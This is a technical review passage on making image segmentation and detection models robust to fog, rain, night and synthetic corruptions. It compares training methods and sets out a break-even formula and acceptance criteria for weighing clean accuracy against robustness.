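Many diffusion pipelines generate an image to fit an existing mask, whereas a person labeling a real photograph draws the mask to fit the object. The generator usually puts a car roughly in the masked area, but the edge of a pole or the outline of a rider can be several pixels off. A segmentation model then trains on wrong labels along the boundaries that fog and darkness already make hard to see.

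Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Perfect Data?*, don't try to correct these labels. They give uncertain boundary pixels more weight in the loss. They find the boundary region by expanding and shrinking each mask and taking the difference, then measure the model's uncertainty at each pixel by the entropy $H$ of its class probabilities. The weight of a boundary pixel is

$$w = 1 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{H - \mu_H}{\sigma_H}\right)$$

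where $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy over the boundary pixels in the batch. With their setting of $\alpha = 3$, a boundary pixel of average uncertainty gets a weight of 2.5, and the most uncertain ones approach 4. All other pixels have a weight of 1.

Kim and colleagues emphasize the generated edges even though the labels there are the least reliable. They argue that these imprecise edges vary so much in appearance that a model can learn from them what boundaries look like in unfamiliar conditions. Their full method also keeps a running average of boundary features for each class at three thicknesses, pulls new features toward it, and gradually shifts training toward images with a high loss.

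Training used frames from the video game GTA, and testing used real photographs. The next table gives the average mIoU on ACDC and Dark Zurich, a set of night-time images, for a model with SegFormer's largest backbone.

| Training | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Game images only | 27.9 |
| With diffusion images | 34.8 |
| With boundary weighting | 35.1 |
| With boundary averages | 36.3 |
| With weighting and averages | 36.2 |
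| With weighting, averages and hard-image sampling | 38.0 |

Every row after the second also includes the diffusion images. They raised the score by 7.0 points despite the misplaced edges, while boundary weighting on its own added only 0.2. The largest gain after that came from sampling hard images, which doesn't address misalignment. Boundary weighting adds little overhead and is probably harmless, but it accounts for little of the full method's improvement.

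The large gain from diffusion images contrasts with the results of Shapiro and colleagues, possibly because the baseline models were trained on different kinds of images. Game frames look quite unlike photographs, so almost any realistic variety helps a model trained on them. A model already trained on clear photographs from the same cameras has much less to gain.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, take the opposite approach and delete suspect labels. They edit real photographs with a diffusion model, then run a segmentation model trained on real images on the results. If the loss at a pixel is more than twice or less than half the average for its class on real photographs, they drop that pixel's label. They designed the filter to clean test sets. In training, it would also remove some of the correctly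 labeled but difficult pixels that Kim and colleagues emphasize.

A third option is to limit what the generator can change. Shapiro and colleagues blend the restyled image with the simulator's original, taking 90% of the color from the generator for buildings and sky but only 10% for cars and traffic lights. This keeps the outlines of important objects close to their labels, but it also reduces the variety in how those objects look.

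### A recipe from the 2026 UG2+ contest

The 2026 UG2+ contest used the same kind of paired clean and degraded photographs as *WeatherProof*, with 513 training scenes and 38 test scenes from fixed outdoor cameras. Xu and colleagues, whose contest entry found no benefit in consistency losses, built their training recipe around the small SegMAN-S network:

1. Start from weights trained for segmentation on ADE20K.
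2. Draw clean and degraded images with equal probability.
3. Choose a scene first and then one of its frames. Scenes have between 15 and over 600 frames, so drawing frames directly would let a few scenes dominate.
4. Apply an artificial degradation to half of the clean images. Of these, 29% get blur, 26% darkness, 16% snow, 16% haze and 13% glare, each at a light, medium or heavy setting.

They held out 103 of the training scenes for validation:

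| Training | Validation mIoU |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 59.3 |
| Degraded images only | 61.2 |
| Both | 62.9 |
| With ADE20K weights | 65.0 |
| With balanced scenes | 65.7 |
| With half of the clean images degraded | 66.4 |
| With all of the clean images degraded | 64.5 |

Each row down to 66.4 adds one change to the row above it, and the last row raises the augmentation probability from 0.5 to 1.0. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop at 1.0 to a mismatch between artificial and real degradations. A simpler explanation may be that the model no longer sees any clean images at 1.0, since the first three rows suggest that it benefits from having both clean and degraded images. Adding degraded copies while keeping the clean originals would show which explanation is right.

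It is unclear what caused these gains. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues report the same three scores of 62.9, 65.7 and 66.4 for adding small feature-adjusting modules to none, two or all four stages of the backbone. The modules and the training recipe can't both account for the whole improvement. The versions that scored 65.7 and 66.4 on validation both scored 59.9 on the test scenes, so the last 0.7 points didn't carry over. Xu and colleagues tried more than 45 configurations, so some small validation gains are likely to be luck.

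The percentages in the fourth step are the frequencies of each degradation in the test set. Using them is sensible for a contest, or for an operator who knows what weather a camera will face, but it weakens any claim that the model can handle unseen weather. A fairer test of that claim would leave one degradation, such as glare, out of both the artificial and the real training images.

SegFormer-B5 fell from 65.7 mIoU on validation to 49.9 on the test scenes, while SegMAN-S, with fewer than half the parameters, fell from 66.4 to 59.9. Xu and colleagues conclude that the recipe matters more than model size when training data is limited, but they don't state SegFormer-B5's recipe. The only shared step they describe is averaging each model's predictions over all frames of a scene, after training. The ten-point difference on the test scenes could therefore come from the recipe, the architecture,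 the size or some combination. SegMAN-L, the other large model in the comparison, has no test score.

Part of the drop also comes from the test scenes being new places. A model can memorize a few hundred fixed camera views and then fail at a new location even on a clear day. SegFormer-B5 was the most robust SegFormer on Cityscapes-C, where the training and test images come from similar street scenes. Scores on clean images of the contest's test scenes would help separate the effect of weather from the effect of location.

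In the same entry, an extra loss on object boundaries, a module for combining scales and an early merging of features each lowered validation mIoU, by 0.5 to 3.0 points. Giving the network the image's frequency components raised it by 0.5 points, but this gain overlapped with the gain from the artificial degradations. In a separate entry, Chai and colleagues gained only 0.01 mIoU by averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image, far less than they gained by training on degraded images.

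### Restoring the image before prediction

Developers can try to remove the effects of weather from images instead of training a model on fog or rain. Xu and colleagues added a restoration stage before their segmentation network and found that it reduced accuracy, though they give no scores. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a similar result for detectors from Gupta and colleagues, who compared restoration with training on real and synthetic weather. The restored images looked better but didn't necessarily give the best detection.

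Sakaridis and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They tested three dehazing methods on their real foggy photographs. For the fine-tuned models, they also applied the same method to the training images. The table shows mIoU.

| Dehazing | Original model | Trained on light fog | Trained on medium fog | Trained on thick fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 36.1 |
| MSCNN, a neural network | 34.7 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 36.9 |
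| Dark channel prior | 29.9 | 36.6 | 37.4 | 36.1 |
| Non-local dehazing | 29.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 35.3 |

Putting a dehazing step in front of a model that was not trained on its output is risky. Two of the three methods lowered the original model's score by at least five points. Fine-tuning on dehazed images removed most of that loss. MSCNN gave the best score in the table, 38.3 after training on light fog, and also helped slightly with thick fog. These results are evidence for restoration, but the gains are below one point on 101 photographs, and MSCNN lowered the score by 0.7 points with medium fog.

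The fog formula helps explain why the benefit is so small. Recovering the clear pixel means solving for $R$:

$$R(x) = \frac{I(x) - L\,(1 - t(x))}{t(x)}$$

At 200 meters in the earlier example, $t$ is 0.14, so dividing by it raises the contrast between car and road from 7 back to 50. The division also amplifies the sensor noise by the same factor of about seven, so the car looks clearer to a person but stands out from the noise no better than before. Any error in the estimated depth or fog color degrades the image further. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that adding fog to a clear image is easier than removing it, and that synthetic training images therefore contain fewer artifacts than dehazed ones.

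Rain-removal networks have a similar weakness. Tijink and colleagues note that these networks often train on unrealistic streaks and can erase fine background detail along with the rain, which would be especially harmful for small objects.

A more promising version trains the restoration step together with the detector, as ERUP-YOLO did in 2025, so that the step learns to alter images in ways that improve detection. A fixed restoration method is worth at most one extra run, with the same processing applied in training and testing. The method also has to beat a model trained on synthetic weather by enough to justify the time it adds to every image.

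## Weighing clean accuracy against robustness

Several of the methods covered so far make a model more accurate on corrupted images but less accurate on clean ones. Whether that is a good trade depends mainly on how often the camera will produce badly corrupted images. Each model's clean score and mPC are enough to calculate the share of corrupted images at which the trade breaks even.

### The break-even share

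Suppose a share $q$ of the images is corrupted and the rest are clean. The model's expected accuracy is then

$$E = (1-q)\,P_{\text{clean}} + q\,\mathrm{mPC}$$

Let $L$ be the clean accuracy that a training method costs and $G$ the mPC that it adds. The method changes expected accuracy by $-(1-q)L + qG$, which is positive when

$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Adding stylized copies to the COCO training set lowered a Faster R-CNN's clean AP by 1.7 and raised its mPC by 2.2, so expected AP improves only if more than about 44% of images are corrupted (1.7 / 3.9). On Cityscapes, the method lowered clean AP by 0.1 and raised mPC by 5.0, so the threshold is about 2%. If 10% of images are corrupted, the method lowers expected AP by 1.3 on COCO and raises it by 0.4 on Cityscapes.

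A method that raises the scores on both clean and corrupted images is worth using whatever share of the images is corrupted, and one that lowers both scores is never worth using. Applying PRIME during fine-tuning raised both scores on ADE20K and lowered both on COCO.

The next table applies the formula to other published pairs. The scores for stylized images with R-CNN models and for deformable convolutions come from Michaelis and colleagues, those for YOLOv4 from Ofori-Oduro and Amer, and those for PRIME from Yamada and Otani. The AugMix and OA-Mix scores on Cityscapes come from Lee and colleagues, the PhysAug scores from Xu and colleagues, and the Suppress and Diversify scores from Yang and colleagues. The remaining scores come from the papers that introduced each method.

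| Training method | Model and dataset | Clean change | mPC change | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized copies added | Faster R-CNN, COCO | −1.7 | +2.2 | 44% |
| Stylized copies added | YOLOv4, COCO | −1.7 | +3.0 | 37% |
| Stylized copies added | Mask R-CNN masks, COCO | −1.3 | +2.1 | 38% |
| Stylized copies added | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | −0.1 | +5.0 | 2% |
| Stylized copies added | Mask R-CNN masks, Cityscapes | −0.6 | +4.9 | 11% |
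| Stylized copies only | Faster R-CNN, COCO | −14.8 | −4.1 | never pays |
| Stylized copies only | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | −7.9 | +2.5 | 76% |
| Painting-by-Numbers | DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-50, Cityscapes | −0.5 | +8.9 | 5% |
| AugMix | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | −2.7 | +2.7 | 50% |
| AugMix | YOLOv4, PASCAL VOC | −1.5 | +1.1 | 58% |
| OA-Mix | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | +0.5 | +5.4 | always pays |
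| PhysAug | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | +0.4 | +7.2 | always pays |
| PRIME in fine-tuning | Mask R-CNN, COCO | −5.0 | −3.5 | never pays |
| PRIME in fine-tuning | UperNet, ADE20K | +0.3 | +2.0 | always pays |
| Copies with the test corruptions | YOLOv4, PASCAL VOC | −1.3 | +10.1 | 12% |
| Suppress and Diversify | Faster R-CNN, COCO | −0.4 | +0.7 | 36% |
| Suppress and Diversify | YOLOv8s, COCO | −1.1 | +1.5 | 42% |
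| Suppress and Diversify | Mask2Former, Cityscapes | −2.0 | +6.3 | 24% |
| Average feature added | SegFormer-B5, Cityscapes | −0.2 | +2.6 | 7% |
| Penalty on backbone changes | ResNet-50 detector, COCO | −0.8 | +2.4 | 25% |
| Deformable convolutions | Faster R-CNN, COCO | +3.7 | +4.2 | always pays |

Stylized copies break even at similar shares for three models on COCO, between 37% and 44%. This makes it less likely that the poor result for Faster R-CNN was an accident of one training run. The 12% break-even share for copies with the test corruptions is too favorable, because that model was trained on the same corruptions it was tested on.

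### What the calculation assumes

"Corrupted" here means as badly damaged as the average benchmark image, a level of damage that halved Faster R-CNN's accuracy on COCO. Most rainy photographs are much less damaged, so the 44% doesn't mean that stylized training is worthwhile in a city where it rains on half the days. A developer who knows which corruptions to expect can replace mPC with a weighted average of the scores on those corruptions. The shares for PRIME aren't directly comparable with the others, because Yamada and Otani's corruptions seem to be milder than the benchmark's.

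The formula also treats a point of accuracy as equally valuable in all conditions. If a point on corrupted images is worth $k$ times as much as one on clean images, the break-even share becomes

$$q = \frac{L}{L+kG}$$

With $k = 3$, stylized copies on COCO would break even at 20% instead of 44%. Someone building a driver-assistance system might well choose a $k$ above 1, because the driver sees less in fog too and relies more on the system.

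AP comes from a single ranking of all the boxes in a test set, so confident false boxes on corrupted images can rank above correct boxes on clean ones. The AP of a mixed set can therefore differ from the weighted average of the clean and corrupted scores. The same is true of mIoU, which isn't a simple average over images either. AP also tends to fall as a test set grows, which is why Michaelis and colleagues made all their weather test sets the same size, 725 images. When the choice between two models is close, it's better to build a test set with the expected share of corrupted images and score both on it.

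Small errors in the inputs can change the break-even share considerably. If the true mPC gain on COCO were 1.2 instead of 2.2, the share would be 59%, and with a gain of 3.2 it would be 35%. The clean loss of 0.1 on Cityscapes is too small to distinguish from zero, so its break-even share of 2% is best read as no measurable loss on clean images.

### What the averages hide

A method can improve a model's average performance under corruption and still make it worse at something important. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on stylized images raised a Faster R-CNN's mPC on Cityscapes-C, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 under elastic warping and from 24.1 to 22.7 under low contrast. The drop under elastic warping is about as large as the drop on clean images (42.2 to 36.3). Elastic warping barely affects this detector, so its score there mostly follows its clean accuracy. Results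 on mild corruptions in general are likely to resemble results on clean images more than results on the rest of the benchmark.

Including a corruption in training doesn't guarantee an improvement on it either. GSES, which distorts a random selection of pixels, included snow and frost in its training distortions. At severity 3 on PASCAL VOC, it raised YOLOv4's average by 6.8 points, but the score fell from 57.4 to 56.9 on snow and from 60.6 to 60.0 on frost. Those drops are small enough to be chance, but a developer mainly concerned with winter weather would care more that neither score improved.

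Gains can be just as uneven across classes. Ofori-Oduro and Amer trained YOLOv4 on COCO with and without GSES and tested it on two driving datasets without further training. On KITTI, average accuracy rose from 30.1 to 31.7. Bicycles rose from 4.1 to 9.3, accounting for about 60% of that gain, while cars gained 0.1. On BDD100K, bicycles gained only 0.1, while traffic lights gained 3.1. A gain on one class in one dataset is weak evidence that the method helps with that class elsewhere. Rare classes need particular attention because fully stylized training cut DeepLabv3+'s IoU by more than 25 points on motorcycles and about two on cars.

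Performance on small objects is harder to judge from published results. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that detectors with a higher overall AP also had a higher AP on small, medium and large objects, both on clean images and under the two corruptions it checked. This justifies ranking finished detectors by overall AP, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a change in training, which can hide small objects in the training images while leaving large ones visible. Any comparison between two versions of the same detector should therefore include the AP for small objects.

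Averages over real weather can also hide gains and losses in individual conditions. With Suppress and Diversify, the average score of CCNet, a segmentation model, on ACDC barely changed, from 41.5 to 41.2, but its score rose from 8.7 to 13.9 at night and fell from 49.9 to 44.5 in rain. DeepLabv3+ improved slightly in fog, rain and snow, but its score at night fell from 13.3 to 11.0.

### Stylized training in real weather and rendered fog

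Michaelis and colleagues tested whether their gains on synthetic corruptions carried over to natural conditions. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather or daytime photographs from BDD100K, with and without stylized images, and tested it on photographs taken in rain, in snow and at night. They also tested their Cityscapes detectors on the rendered fog of Foggy Cityscapes. All scores are AP.

| Test images | Originals | Stylized copies only | Both |
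|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, light | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, medium | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

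Training on both kinds of image gave the best score in every difficult condition and barely lowered the score on clear images. But the gains on real photographs were at most one point, compared with 7.5 points in dense rendered fog.

Part of the reason is that the real conditions did less damage, so there was less accuracy to regain. But adding stylized copies also regained a smaller share of the loss in those conditions. Snow lowered the ordinary detector's score by 4.2 points relative to clear weather, and the stylized copies regained 0.6 points, or 14% of that loss. They regained 12% at night, compared with 42% in dense rendered fog and 21% on the synthetic corruptions of Cityscapes-C. The method seems to suit rendered fog better than real snow or darkness, although the percentages for BDD100K are rough because the clear and snowy photographs also show different scenes.

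The experiment doesn't test on real fog because the BDD100K validation set contains only 13 foggy images. The gains of 0.4 to 1.0 AP could also be partly due to chance. All three results improved, which is encouraging, but this is weak evidence for accepting any meaningful loss of clean accuracy.

### Whether synthetic scores predict real-weather scores

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* provides the broadest test of this question by comparing segmentation models on synthetic corruptions and ACDC. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) give the exact figures for this comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

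| Synthetic score | Real score on ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

The worst synthetic score predicted ACDC results slightly better than the mean did. Correlations were similar with accuracy per class or per pixel in place of mIoU.

A correlation of 0.759 means that the synthetic average accounts for about 58% of the variation between models on ACDC. The average is therefore useful for shortlisting models, but two models a point or two apart could easily rank in the opposite order in real weather. The brightness result is unsurprising because the synthetic corruption lightens images, whereas night darkens them. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that synthetic fog does not capture how real fog distorts a scene. Another possible reason is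 that segmentation models differ too little in real fog for any score to separate them well. The six ordinary models that Yang and colleagues tested on ACDC scored between 57.7 and 63.3 in fog, but between 5.6 and 25.5 at night.

The correlations are imprecise because the study lists only 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. Assuming the models are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.53 to 0.89 for the mean score and about zero to 0.65 for fog. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models, such as the six sizes of SegFormer, are closely related. Synthetic frost appears to predict performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does, but this may not hold with more models.

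The study compares different models, so it can't show whether a training method that raises one model's synthetic score also helps that model in real weather. Yang and colleagues' results for Suppress and Diversify allow a rough check:

| Model | Ordinary score, Cityscapes-C | Ordinary score, ACDC | Gain, Cityscapes-C | Gain, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 36.2 | 43.0 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
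| PSPNet | 34.3 | 39.2 | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | 40.8 | 47.1 | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | 34.0 | 41.5 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | 34.5 | 40.1 | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | 33.1 | 36.3 | +3.5 | +3.8 |

The ordinary scores on the two datasets have a correlation of 0.92, which agrees with Agnihotri and colleagues, but the gains have a correlation of −0.38. With only six models and one training method, that negative correlation means little and can't establish that synthetic gains are useless as a guide. The results do show that a strong correlation between scores doesn't guarantee one between gains. Other methods have done better. For example, changes to self-attention in FAN-B-Hybrid gained 2.4 points on Cityscapes-C and 3.0 on ACDC.

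There is less evidence for detection, since *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested detectors only on synthetic corruptions. It found a very strong correlation between scores on the standard corruptions and scores on a set that uses scene depth, but both sets are artificial. The Diverse Weather Dataset allows a partial check because its rain is rendered but its clear-night images are real photographs. On those photographs, ordinary training scored 37.5, OA-Mix 38.6 and PhysAug 44.9, the same order as on Cityscapes-C. PhysAug added about 7 points on both tests, while OA-Mix added 5.4 points on Cityscapes-C but only 1.1 at night.

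### Acceptance criteria

It's best to write the criteria down before looking at the final scores, because with this many numbers almost any model looks good on some of them. A new model should replace the baseline only if it meets all of these:

- **The clean loss is within budget.** Rearranging the break-even formula gives the largest acceptable loss as $L = qG/(1-q)$. If 10% of images are corrupted and mPC rises by 5 points, the budget is about 0.6 points.
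- **The mPC gain is larger than chance would explain.** With three runs per model and as much variation as Ofori-Oduro and Amer found for YOLOv4, mPC differences below 0.8 points and clean differences below 0.3 could easily be chance.
- **No expected corruption gets clearly worse.** A camera that compresses its images needs a limit on the JPEG loss, whatever happens to the average.
- **Important classes and small objects hold up.** For a driving system this would include pedestrians and cyclists, with separate limits on clean and corrupted images.
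- **Real images from new places confirm the gain.** A few hundred labeled photographs in the expected weather are more informative than another synthetic test. They should come from locations absent from training, since SegFormer-B5 lost 16 points between the validation and test scenes of the 2026 UG2+ contest.

Across dozens of classes and corruptions, some apparent drops in accuracy will be due to chance. A drop in one of them should be checked in another run with new seeds before the model is rejected.

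### What to remove when clean accuracy falls too far

The most reliable way to find the cause of lost clean accuracy is to retrain the model several times, leaving out one method each time. The developer then divides the clean accuracy regained by the mPC lost for each method. The method with the highest ratio should be removed first. The developer then needs to measure the remaining ratios again, because methods that overlap can partly replace each other.

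If there isn't enough compute for that, the published trade-offs suggest this order:

1. **Restore the clean originals.** If stylized or degraded images have replaced ordinary ones, adding the originals back is the cheapest fix. On Cityscapes, it reduced the clean loss from stylized training from 7.9 points to 0.1.
2. **Weaken or remove plain AugMix or PRIME in a detector.** AugMix broke even only at 50% or more, and PRIME at its default strength never paid on COCO. OA-Mix and PhysAug are better candidates if the detector still needs augmentation.
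3. **Remove feature regularizers with small gains.** Suppress and Diversify is an obvious candidate, given its small gains in real weather.
4. **Reduce the share of stylized, distorted or synthetic weather images.** Halving the share is worth a run before removing them altogether, particularly if they help with a condition the camera will meet.
5. **Loosen the limits on fine-tuning.** A weaker penalty on backbone changes, or a short period of full training after freezing, lets the model adapt more closely to its task.
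6. **Change the backbone last.** A stronger backbone usually improves both scores. In the tests by Michaelis and colleagues, replacing ResNet-50 with the largest ResNeXt added 5.0 AP on clean COCO images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Going back to a weaker backbone would give up both gains, so the only good reason to do it is that the model is too slow or too large for its hardware.
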